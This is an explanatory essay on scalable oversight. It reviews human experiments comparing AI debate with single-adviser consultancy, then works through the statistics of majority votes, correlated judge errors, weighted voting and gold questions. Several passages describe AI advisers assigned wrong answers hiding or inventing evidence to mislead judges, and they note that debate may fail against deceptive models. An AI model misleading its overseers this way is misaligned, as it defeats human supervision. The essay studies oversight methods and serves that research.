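Nobody in the second experiment had a reason to tell participants where the AI had gone wrong, but in a debate, an opponent does. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges.

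Suppose an AI supports a false answer with ten statements, nine of them true. A judge working alone may have to check all ten. An opponent that can win only by defeating the answer does best by pointing out the false statement, and the judge can then concentrate on that one. If the AI replies with another falsehood, the opponent can attack that too. Proponents of debate hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so that the truthful side wins more often. Developers could then reward AI systems for telling the truth by training them to win debates.

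This can fail if the opponent doesn't find the false statement, the judge doesn't understand the objection, or an objection to a true statement sounds just as convincing. Experiments with people are therefore needed to test whether the truthful side has an advantage in practice.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, set up debates as follows:

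1. The researchers take a question about a science-fiction story, the correct answer and a plausible wrong answer. The judge never sees the story.
2. They assign each answer to a copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which can read the story and has instructions to persuade the judge.
3. Both debaters write an argument of up to 150 words at the same time. A program marks any quotes that match the story word for word, and the judge has instructions to trust only those.
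4. Each debater reads the other's argument before writing the next one. There are three rounds.
5. The judge picks an answer and states how confident they are.

In consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for one answer and replies to questions over three rounds. It can write 300 words each round, the same limit as for two debaters. The researchers assign it the correct answer in half of the sessions and the wrong one in the rest, and the judge doesn't know which. A judge who always believed the adviser would be right 50% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy.

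### Early failures and later successes

The first results were discouraging. In two 2022 papers, Parrish and colleagues had people debate hard reading-comprehension questions, and neither one-turn nor two-turn debates helped judges answer them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that judges often did no better with debate than with simple alternatives.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) changed the design by hiding the text from the judge and giving it to the debaters, who were again mostly people. Judges were now more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Many mistakes in consultancy happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. However, Michael and colleagues found no benefit when they used language models as debaters.

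A few months later, Khan and colleagues found a clear benefit using AI debaters. They made the arguments more persuasive by generating 16 versions of each and having a model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. After training and testing 30 recruits, they kept 21 as judges and collected 953 verdicts in the main test.

Human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with about 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers. Judges' confidence was also a better indicator of whether they were right after a debate than after a consultancy. In debates where the judge only read the transcript, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. A developer could accept those verdicts and send the other questions to someone else.

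Khan and colleagues read every transcript that had led a human judge to the wrong answer, along with the judge's explanation. In debates, judges most often went wrong because the debater with the correct answer made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotes. In consultancies, they most often went wrong because they failed to get key quotes from an adviser defending the wrong answer.

These causes suggest why an opponent helps. A consultant can leave out the passage that would sink its case, and a judge who has not read the story may not know to ask for it. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage unprompted. Better debaters should choose better quotes, so this source of error might shrink as models improve, but a more capable consultant might hide the evidence more skilfully. Consistent with this, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate,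 while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

Human judges who could question the debaters between rounds were exactly as accurate as those who only read the transcript. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since questions let judges direct the argument towards whatever they were unsure about. Together with Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, this result suggests that people without expertise often don't know which question would settle the matter.

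### Judges who already have an opinion

Few judges have an opinion about an obscure story before they read the question. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) instead used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and compared judges who held mainstream beliefs with sceptics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) extended this work to subjects on which most people have only weak beliefs. Carro and colleagues report that debate helped their human judges more than it helped Rahman's, although Rahman's judges began with higher accuracy.

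Carro and colleagues asked each participant about a general topic, such as whether humans have built working supersonic aircraft. They then asked about a narrower point, in this example what the United States did about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The participant picked one of two statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and then answered again. Participants could not look anything up. About half held a wrong belief about the general topic.

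In the debate about supersonic flights, one side argued that Concorde entered service in 1976 and that an American ban restricted an existing market. The other replied that the government had only funded exploratory research and that nobody can ban something that doesn't yet work. Both arguments make sense, and a judge who has never heard of Concorde has no text or verified quote to decide between them.

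The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Accuracy after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong at first, then right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right at first, then wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

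The rise in accuracy with debate is statistically significant, but the groups started ten points apart, so the improvement looks larger than the final difference between them, which was about nine points. Chance could easily produce that difference with groups of this size. The final accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Consultancy corrected at least as large a share of judges' initially wrong answers as debate did, but it misled 44% of the judges who started out right, compared with only 11% for debate. So in this experiment at least, debate did more to keep judges from abandoning right answers than to correct wrong ones. Consultancy also raised judges' confidence by 16 points without making them more accurate, so their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right.

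Two other groups in the study read a debate and answered again before taking part in a discussion. Including them gives 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59% after reading a debate. Debate corrected 35% of the judges who were initially wrong and misled 16% of those who were initially right. The larger sample still supports the contrast with consultancy, and its initial accuracy is closer to the consultancy group's.

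Judges' general beliefs made a large difference to their accuracy. In the original debate group, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among judges whose general belief was wrong, so most of them still chose the wrong statement after hearing both sides. Accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among judges whose general belief was right. In consultancy, it fell slightly for both kinds of judges. The researchers wrote the statements from published sources and did not have experts check them, so some of the judges' errors could be due to faulty statements.

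### What the judges could not see

Khan and colleagues' judges were 30 points more accurate than Carro and colleagues', and this seems to be largely because of the hidden story and the quotes. Each verified quote gave judges reliable information they could not have had otherwise. Even a single adviser, wrong in half the sessions, raised accuracy from about 60% to 78%, and adding an opponent raised it another ten points. Most of the improvement over an unaided judge therefore came from access to evidence, much as it had for Si and colleagues' judges.

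Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Without a way to verify quotes, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story without the judge finding out. A verified quote can still be unfair or out of context, so judges still depend on the opponent to add what is missing. Debates about science or mathematics would need other evidence that a judge could trust, such as experimental data or simulator output.

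Carro and colleagues' AI judges fit this explanation, since they probably knew many of the facts already and debate rarely helped them. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before the debates and 79% after, though the fall was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that debate works best when it gives judges information they lack, and less well when judges must give up a belief. According to their summary, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used debates to score AI answers for training, found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

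In real oversight, as in the hidden-text experiments, the AI system will often know things that the judge does not. It may also be better at reasoning, and no quote can show a judge that a long argument is sound. For this reason, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* proposes that advisers stop competing and work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can check. This removes the pressure to persuade, but also each adviser's reason to expose what the other would rather leave out.

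### How often the adviser is wrong

The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of task. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with simple alternatives and found no benefit, whereas Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues compared it with an adviser who was wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues argue for a more demanding comparison called open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it judges correct. They used a conversational form of it in their first experiment and the standard form in their second.

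In open consultancy, judges can do well by deferring to the model. When GPT-4-Turbo could read the story, it correctly answered 92.5% of questions from the same collection that Khan and colleagues used. A person who accepted all its answers would probably have been right more often than the human judges of the debates, who were right 88% of the time. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which a procedure of this kind had helped human judges do better than open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

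Let q be the share of questions the AI gets right. Then

judges' accuracy = q × accuracy when the AI is right + (1 − q) × accuracy when the AI is wrong

In an invented example, hearing an opponent makes judges more sceptical of the AI's answer whether or not it is right:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Overall, q = 50% | Overall, q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's case alone | 95% | 30% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
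| AI's case and an opponent | 85% | 60% | 72.5% | 82.5% |

The opponent raises accuracy by ten percentage points when the AI is right half the time, but lowers it by six when the AI is right 90% of the time. The two procedures are equally accurate when the AI is right 75% of the time (q = 75%), the rate in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments. The judges behave the same way throughout, so experiments with different values of q could reach opposite conclusions about the same procedure.

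Kenton and colleagues (2024) found something similar with AI judges in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. According to Recchia and colleagues, adding an opponent in that study gave no consistent overall advantage over open consultancy. It made judges more accurate when the AI's own answer was wrong and less accurate when that answer was right. Recchia and colleagues saw the same benefit on wrong answers in their own first experiment, without a matching loss on right ones.

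Assigning wrong answers to half of the advisers makes sense for testing what happens when an AI tries to mislead its judge, because an honest model might do so too rarely for an experiment to measure. But a model told to defend a false answer may argue worse than one that is sincerely mistaken or has learned to deceive, especially if its developers trained it to be truthful. Khan and colleagues likewise caution that their debaters' training favoured honesty, and that debate might not work as well with deceptive models.

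## How many judges to use

A developer can also have more people judge each item, without changing what they see on the screen. Several of the experiments described so far did this. Shi and colleagues collected three verdicts on each item, Jain and colleagues collected five or six, and both used the most common answer. Each additional verdict costs about as much as the one before it, but how much it improves accuracy depends mainly on whether judges make mistakes on the same items.

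### Independent judges

The mathematics of majority votes goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, that each judge has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the judges' errors are independent. If so, the probability that the majority is right rises as the (odd) number of judges grows, and approaches 100%.

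With three judges, the majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For judges who are right 70% of the time, this is 0.343 + 0.441, or 78.4%. The same count for five judges gives 83.7%.

| Accuracy of each judge | 3 judges | 5 judges | 7 judges | 11 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
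| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% | 75.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 87.4% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

To see why the numbers rise, suppose three judges have voted and two more join them. The newcomers change the verdict only if the first three split two to one and both newcomers side with the minority. This corrects a wrong majority or spoils a right one. When p is above one half, corrections are more common. In general, going from 2m − 1 judges to 2m + 1 changes the majority's accuracy by

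(2p − 1) × C(2m − 1, m) × [p(1 − p)]^m

where C(2m − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m judges from 2m − 1. The sign depends only on whether p is above or below one half. For p = 0.7, moving from three judges to five (m = 2) adds 0.4 × 3 × 0.0441, or 5.3 points.

Going from one judge to three improves accuracy most when each judge is right about 79% of the time, and even then by less than ten percentage points. Very good judges make few errors to correct, and judges close to 50% accuracy add little information with each vote. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) note in *Get Another Label?* that when judges are 90% accurate, a developer gains little by going from three to eleven.

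Majority vote is not always the right rule for combining judgements. Suppose that, in monitoring, each judge independently catches 60% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A majority of three catches 64.8% and wrongly flags 0.7%. If a single flag is enough to stop an action, the three judges catch 93.6% of dangerous actions but also stop 14.3% of harmless ones. Most of the increase in dangerous actions caught, compared with one judge, therefore comes from the change of rule.

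### When judges share errors

Independence is the assumption that fails most often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that votes may not be statistically independent even when people vote in secret and can't influence each other. Common causes connect the votes, such as the same misleading evidence, the same concepts and methods, or the same noisy room. In AI oversight, judges read the same fluent answer, follow the same guidelines and may see the same AI explanation, so if one judge is wrong, the others are more likely to have been misled too.

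In the error formula for averaged scores, the part that depends on correlation and the number of judges is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. Independent judges would give σ²/n. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges a correlated panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 count as about 2.3 independent judges, because 5/(1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 2.3. Adding more judges at the same correlation brings the effective number closer to 1/0.3, so the panel never counts as more than about 3.3 independent judges.

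| Error correlation ρ | 3 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

With ρ = 0.3, expanding the panel from five judges to ten adds less than half an effective judge, while keeping five judges and reducing ρ to 0.1 adds more than one.

The effective number of judges is exact for the variance of an average, but only a rough guide to majority votes. In an invented example, two panels of three judges each assess 100 items. In both panels, every judge is right on 75 items and any two judges are both right on 60 items, so ρ = 0.2.

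| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 55 | 45 |
| Exactly two right | 15 | 45 |
| Exactly one right | 30 | 0 |
| None right | 0 | 10 |
| Majority right | 70 | 90 |

Panel A's majority vote is less accurate than a single judge, while panel B's is more accurate than the majority vote of three independent judges (84.4%). The panels differ in how many judges err at once. In panel A, errors tend to come in pairs, which is just enough to win the vote. Most of panel B's wrong votes don't affect the result, because its judges either err alone and are outvoted, or all err together when two wrong votes would have been enough. A developer therefore can't predict the accuracy of a majority vote from only the judges' accuracy and their correlation.

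### Easy and misleading items

Judges' errors can be correlated even when the judges vote without communicating, because items vary in difficulty and some are so hard that most people get them wrong.

Suppose each judge is right 85% of the time on four fifths of the items. The other fifth are misleading, perhaps because a wrong answer is better written, and each judge is right on them only 35% of the time. A single judge is then right on 75% of all items (0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 35%).

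| Judges | Ordinary items | Misleading items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 35.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 28.2% | 80.8% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 23.5% | 82.6% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 20.0% | 83.0% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 17.2% | 83.0% |
| 21 | over 99.9% | 7.7% | 81.5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

Accuracy peaks at seven judges and then falls, because the majority soon gets almost all the ordinary items right, while adding judges continues to make it wrong on more of the misleading ones. Going from five judges to seven adds 1.2 points to overall accuracy through the ordinary items and subtracts 0.7 through the misleading ones. Going from seven to nine adds 0.52 points and subtracts 0.56. With an unlimited panel, the majority is right on every ordinary item and wrong on every misleading one, so its accuracy equals the share of ordinary items.

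Five independent judges who were each right 75% of the time on every item would reach 89.6%. The seven-point gap between that and 82.6% comes entirely from the mix of items. Across the whole set, the judges who reach 82.6% have an error correlation of about 0.21, although their votes on any given item are independent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between the theorem's two assumptions, that votes are independent and that judges are right more than half the time. Votes look independent only if we hold fixed everything that could influence them all, including how misleading the item is. But then we can no longer assume that judges are right more than half the time, because on a misleading item they are not.

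Adding judges never lowers accuracy if the items meet a further condition. There must be at least as many items on which judges are right 65% of the time as items on which they are right 35% of the time, and the same must hold for every other pair of values equally far from one half. In the formula for adding two judges, p(1 − p) is the same at 35% and 65%, and 2p − 1 differs only in sign, so the gain on each 65% item cancels the loss on a 35% item. The invented example breaks this condition because it has no 65% items. Real collections of AI outputs may or may not meet it. A set of routine answers with a few very persuasive false ones would resemble the example.

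### Votes in the fact-checking study

In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues had an average of 5.5 usable ratings for each of the 1,918 sentences. Single judges were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes were right 80.6% of the time. Five independent, equally accurate judges would have been right about 90% of the time. Voting therefore raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with the roughly 15 that the theorem predicts. If the higher majority figure in the paper's appendix is correct, the gain was 9.6 points. The result is closer to the example with misleading items than to independence, although many other mixes of items would also produce it.

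The way the study handled ties may explain part of the shortfall. When the votes on a sentence were tied, the researchers marked it "inaccurate", which is an error whenever the sentence was accurate. Six independent judges who are each right three times in four would tie on 13% of items, so the rule could affect quite a few sentences. An odd number of judges avoids ties.

Voting helped more on the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident, once judges could see the quotes it had found as evidence. Individual judges were then right 75.1% of the time, the same as unaided judges on the full set, but their majority was right on 84.5% of the sentences, a gain of 9.4 points. Showing everyone the same quotes could reduce the gain from voting by making judges err together. But the quotes may have settled most of the sentences that had misled a majority of people, which would leave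 errors that were more scattered and easier to outvote. Some of these judges may also have had practice from earlier runs, so the larger gain may have little to do with the quotes.

In the third wave of the study, single unaided judges were 82.7% accurate, two percentage points higher than majorities of five or six judges in the first wave, although using the appendix's figure for the first wave would reverse this result. Still, a developer trying to remove errors that judges share may gain more from better judges than from additional ones.

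### More items or more judges per item

A developer who can pay for 1,000 verdicts might have one person judge each of 1,000 items, or five people judge each of 200. If the aim is to measure a system's average quality, the first plan is usually better. Let true quality vary between answers with a variance of 4, and let each judge add private error with a variance of 4. With N answers and K judges for each, the variance of the average score is

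4/N + 4/(N × K)

The budget fixes N × K, so the second term is the same under every plan, and the first is smallest when N is as large as possible. The standard error of the average is about 0.09 points with one judge per answer and about 0.15 with five.

The aim could instead be to estimate the share of answers that are correct. Judges' mistakes then bias the estimate, and adding items doesn't remove the bias. If judges are right 75% of the time on correct and incorrect answers alike, a system that answers 80% of questions correctly will appear to answer 65% correctly. With majorities of five independent judges, the figure would be 74%. Comparisons between two systems are less affected, because the errors shrink the gap between them without reversing it. A true gap of 10 points looks like 5 with single judges and 6.9 with majorities of three. But for the same total number of verdicts, using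 three judges per item means judging a third as many items. This raises the standard error by a factor of about 1.7, while the visible gap grows only by a factor of 1.4. Single verdicts on more items are therefore still better for telling which system is better.

Choosing those items well can also help, but choosing them badly does more harm. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on multiple-choice questions, of which it answered 80.5% correctly. They grouped its answers by stated confidence and drew 200 in total for checking. A plain random sample of 200 would give a typical error of about 2.8 percentage points in the estimated accuracy. Sampling each group in proportion to its size reduced this to 2.5, while taking the same number from each group, however small, raised it to 4.6. All three figures are based on the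 assumption that every human check is correct.

The case for more judges is stronger when people disagree for reasons other than error. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes simulations based on real ratings of toxic comments, offensive language and the safety of chatbot conversations. The simulations compare an artificial model whose answers have the same spread as people's with a copy that has some answers altered. A good division of the budget between items and judges should reliably show that the altered copy is worse. Adding items generally helped more than adding judges when the score was agreement with the majority. When the score compared a model's answers with the whole range of human answers, adding judges per item helped more, and developers often needed over ten instead of the usual one to five.

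*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind that summary, reports that 1,000 verdicts or fewer were enough on every dataset for at least one way of scoring. The workable design with the fewest verdicts almost always had more than ten judges per item.

Those simulations treated every verdict as coming from a different person. In practice, one judge rates many items, and a strict judge is strict on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by resampling judges along with all their verdicts. In a dataset of toxic comments where the same people had rated batches of twenty, the number of verdicts needed to detect the worse model by majority agreement rose from 500 to 2,500.

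The table gives the smallest budgets that worked when 30% of the worse model's answers were altered at random. The last column is the budget divided by the number of judges per item.

| | Verdicts needed | Judges per item | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations, agreement with majority | 5,000 | 40 | 125 |
| Chatbot conversations, spread of answers | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Toxic comments, agreement with majority | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 |
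| Toxic comments, spread of answers | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |

Chatbot safety was an exception to the general rule, since even agreement with the majority required 40 people per conversation. People may be so evenly divided on some of these conversations that the majority changes from one small panel to the next.

This table doesn't justify evaluating a chatbot on only ten conversations. In the simulation, the worse model's faults are spread at random over all items, so any ten will contain some. A real system may fail only on medical questions, or only after a long exchange, and ten conversations could easily include neither. The simulations can't capture this reason for using more items.

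Studies with narrower aims have used fewer judges. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether an AI judge can replace people, uses three human judgements per item by default and recommends at least 100 items. AI judges that passed with 300 items had usually passed with about 100. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), crowd workers checked explanations of what individual neurons in an AI model respond to. For most budgets, two workers per input gave the smallest error when the calculation used no prior estimate, and one was enough when it started from another AI model's estimate. The researchers chose two workers per input and 90 inputs per neuron, which cost about 70 cents per neuron.

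When verdicts are used to train a model, whether to collect more verdicts per example or more examples depends on how accurate the judges are and how many examples the model already has. Sheng and colleagues compared the two options on twelve standard datasets in which each example had two possible answers. They hid the correct labels and simulated judges who gave the right one with a fixed probability. When the judges were right 60% of the time and the model already had 100 examples, collecting further verdicts on the same examples improved it more than adding new examples. When the judges were right 80% of the time and the model had only 50 examples, new examples were better. A model that has seen few examples learns from almost any new one, but once it has plenty of badly labelled examples, it gains more from cleaner labels.

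The best number of judges also depends on the relative cost of examples and verdicts. In another test, obtaining an example cost three times as much as one verdict, so collecting five verdicts per example instead of one meant half as many examples for the same money. With judges at 60% accuracy, this still gave better models on eleven of the twelve datasets and a tie on the other. In AI oversight, examples are rarely so expensive relative to verdicts, because an AI system can generate another answer for almost nothing. Most of the cost comes from reading the answer, which every additional judge has to do again.

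Sheng and colleagues also tried training on the split of votes instead of the majority label. If three of five judges said yes, the training data included the example under both answers, weighted by the votes. When judges were 60% accurate, this worked at least as well as a majority label and usually better, but at 80% it made no difference. A reward model could use split votes in the same way, since a 3 to 2 preference between two answers implies a smaller gap in reward than a 5 to 0 preference.

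These simulated judges were all equally good, erred independently and found every example equally hard. The researchers list these assumptions as limitations and expect real judges to have correlated errors. If some items were misleading, collecting more verdicts on each item would make some labels more reliably wrong, so the results probably overstate how much additional judges help.

### A third judge only after a disagreement

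If the first two judges on a panel of three agree, the third can't change the majority. A developer can therefore collect two verdicts on every item and ask for a third only when the first two differ.

Collecting a third verdict only when the first two judges disagree gives the same accuracy as collecting three verdicts on every item. Two independent judges who are each right 75% of the time agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of items. The other 37.5% need a third verdict, so the average is 2.375 verdicts per item. Accuracy is 84.4% either way, with about a fifth less work. With panels of five, stopping as soon as three judges agree takes 3.8 verdicts on average instead of 5. Later judges have to wait for earlier verdicts, so each item takes longer to finish.

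Saving judgements by calling a third judge only when the first two disagree does not reduce the panel's shared errors. In the example with ordinary and misleading items, the first two judges agree on a wrong answer for 10.3% of all items, so the third judge never sees these items. More than four fifths of them are misleading items.

Sheng and colleagues compared ways of choosing which examples should get more verdicts. Each example started with three verdicts, and the simulated judges were right 60% of the time. The figures are the trained models' average accuracy across all twelve datasets as the number of verdicts grew.

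| Where further verdicts go | Model accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equally to all examples | 73.7% |
| Where the votes leave the answer uncertain | 76.4% |
| Where a trained model is uncertain | 78.8% |
| Where both are uncertain | 79.5% |

The method that used both kinds of uncertainty beat the equal split on every dataset. The trained model has learned from other examples, so its uncertainty can be high even when all the judges agreed on an example. It therefore flags some errors that a rule based on disagreement alone would miss.

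How one measures uncertainty in the votes makes a large difference. Picking the examples with the most evenly divided votes did worse in the long run than treating all examples equally. With judges at 60% accuracy, an example with 600 votes for yes and 400 for no is more evenly divided than one with 2 votes to 1, although its answer is almost certain. The rule kept requesting verdicts on a small set of such examples and never returned to those where the votes were unanimous but wrong.

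The better measure takes the number of votes into account. It assumes that every possible share of yes votes is equally likely before voting, then uses the votes so far to calculate the probability that the true share is on the other side of one half from the current majority. This probability is 31% after a 2–1 vote, 6% after 3–0, and under 2% after 5–0. A 3–0 vote can therefore still get another check, but only after the split votes.

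### Discussion before voting

A majority vote loses what only a minority of judges know. On the misleading items in the earlier example, a majority of five is right only 23.5% of the time, but at least one of the five is right 88% of the time. If that person could show the others what they had missed, the group would get far more of these items right by discussing them than by voting alone. Discussion could do harm on the ordinary items, where at least one of the five is wrong 56% of the time and might be the most persuasive person in the group. Whether judges should talk before voting depends on whether those who are right or those who are wrong persuade the others more often.

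Seeing other people's answers without their reasons appears to be harmful. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), 144 students estimated facts such as crime figures and could revise each estimate over five rounds. In some conditions, they saw either the average of the others' answers or the full list between rounds. Their estimates then moved closer together, but the group as a whole came no closer to the truth, and the students grew more confident. In the error formula, sharing answers raised ρ and left b unchanged.

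In *Optimally Interacting Minds* (Bahrami et al., 2010), pairs of people watched two brief displays, and each person decided which one contained a faint target. When the partners disagreed, they discussed it and gave a joint answer. Pairs whose members were about equally good at spotting the target did better than their better member alone, even when nobody told them whether their answers were right. When one partner was much better at the task than the other, the pair did worse than that partner alone.

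Their explanation is that partners tell each other how confident they are on each trial and go with the more confident one. If s₁ and s₂ measure how sensitive each partner is to the target, the model predicts a joint sensitivity of

(s₁ + s₂) / √2

Two equally sensitive partners are 41% more sensitive together than either is alone. But if the weaker partner's sensitivity is less than about 41% of the stronger one's, the pair does worse than the stronger partner would alone. This happens because each partner's confidence is relative to their own ability, so the weaker one sounds sure too often. By analogy, a security expert might review code better alone than with a novice.

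Discussion can help larger groups too. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Navajas and colleagues asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each. The average of four groups' answers, from twenty people, was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual first answers.

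This result is consistent with the one from Lorenz and colleagues. People within each group of five could exchange reasons and challenge a bad estimate, but the groups did not hear each other, so their errors could still cancel when the researchers averaged across groups. A single discussion among all twenty people would have lost the benefit of averaging separate groups.

None of the three experiments used AI outputs. The participants estimated numbers or looked for a faint target, and nobody had written a persuasive case for the wrong answer. AISI cites Bahrami and colleagues and Navajas and colleagues as starting points in its research agenda, but lists pooling and discussion among the questions researchers still have to test for AI alignment. If judges check a long AI answer in different ways, discussion could spread a correction that only one of them found. But it might do little except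 raise their confidence if they have all read the same plausible explanation.

As with AI advice, a developer can test whether discussion helps by having judges record a private verdict before it and another one afterwards. If discussion doesn't help, the developer can still use the private verdicts for an ordinary vote.

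## Choosing, weighting and training judges

A panel can do worse than its best member. Suppose that one judge is right on 90% of items, four others are right on 60%, and their errors are independent. Under a simple majority vote, the panel is right if the best judge is right along with at least two of the others, or if the best judge is wrong but at least three of the others are right:

0.9 × 82.1% + 0.1 × 47.5% = 78.6%

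The developer pays for five verdicts on each item, but the combined verdict is more than 11 points less accurate than the best judge alone. The majority-vote theorem does not apply here because it assumes equally accurate judges. Dropping the weaker judges or giving their votes less weight would avoid the loss, but the developer first has to find out which judges are weaker.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

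Let p be the probability that a judge is right, and suppose that yes and no are equally likely before anyone votes. If the answer is yes, the judge votes yes with probability p. If it is no, the judge votes yes with probability 1 − p. A yes vote therefore multiplies the odds in favour of yes by p/(1 − p), and a no vote divides them by the same amount. When errors are independent, these factors multiply across judges, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

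log odds of yes = total weight of yes voters − total weight of no voters

where each judge's weight is w = log(p/(1 − p)).

The answer with more total weight is the more likely one. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) showed in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* that no other way of combining such votes is right more often. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) contains a short proof. It pairs each possible set of correct judges with the opposite case, in which those judges are wrong and all the others are correct. A voting rule can get only one case in each pair right, so the best rule always picks the more probable one, and the log-odds weights do this.

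| Accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 |

In the panel of five, the best judge has a weight of 2.20 and the other four have a combined weight of 1.62. The weighted vote therefore always follows the best judge, so it is right 90% of the time and the other four add nothing. Overruling the best judge would take six judges who are each right 60% of the time, all voting against the best one. This would happen so rarely that having six such judges instead of four would raise accuracy only from 90.0% to 90.1%.

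Weighting changes little when judges are similarly accurate. If three judges are right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time, the two weaker judges together outweigh the strongest, so the weighted verdict is the same as the simple majority.

If yes and no are not equally likely, the developer adds the log odds from before the vote. Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are dangerous, and two independent judges, each right 90% of the time on dangerous and harmless actions alike, both flag an action as dangerous. The chance that it is dangerous rises to about 45%. The action is still more likely to be harmless, so a rule that only minimised wrong verdicts would allow it, but a developer who wants to prevent accidents would stop it.

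### Gold questions

The log-odds rule requires each judge's accuracy, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) points out that Nitzan and Paroush's result does not cover accuracies estimated from data. Developers usually estimate them with gold questions, items with known answers that they mix into the ordinary work. With n gold questions, the standard error of a judge's score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

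For a judge who is right 80% of the time, 20 gold questions give a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and halving it takes 80 questions. Such a judge could easily score 14 or 18 out of 20, which would give weights of 0.85 and 2.20 respectively. A perfect score would give infinite weight, although a judge who is right 90% of the time gets all 20 right about one time in eight. A common remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer before calculating, which limits the weight after a perfect score to 3.04.

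Luck also affects selection. If 100 judges are all right 75% of the time, about two of them will score at least 19 out of 20 on a test. If a developer hired those two, their expected accuracy on new items would still be 75%. Testing the top scorers again on different questions gives a fairer estimate of their accuracy.

Gold questions can also motivate judges, because a developer can pay a bonus for a good score. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, modelled this as a contract in which judges choose how much effort to make. If effort were fixed, adding questions would quickly make the test more reliable. But judges who know that good work will pass a long test can make less effort, until they are close to the pass mark, where passing still depends partly on luck. The variance of the result then shrinks only in proportion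 to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred questions.

They also conclude that gold questions need clear answers and should resemble the rest of the work. To find such questions among pairs of chatbot answers, they took the pairs on which an existing reward model was most certain. On most of six datasets, the reward model's choice matched the recorded human preference for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. In an experiment with 90 judges, they compared these questions with common survey attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Judges who got every gold question right did better on the remaining items than those who missed at least one, and the gap was wider with the realistic questions than with the attention checks.

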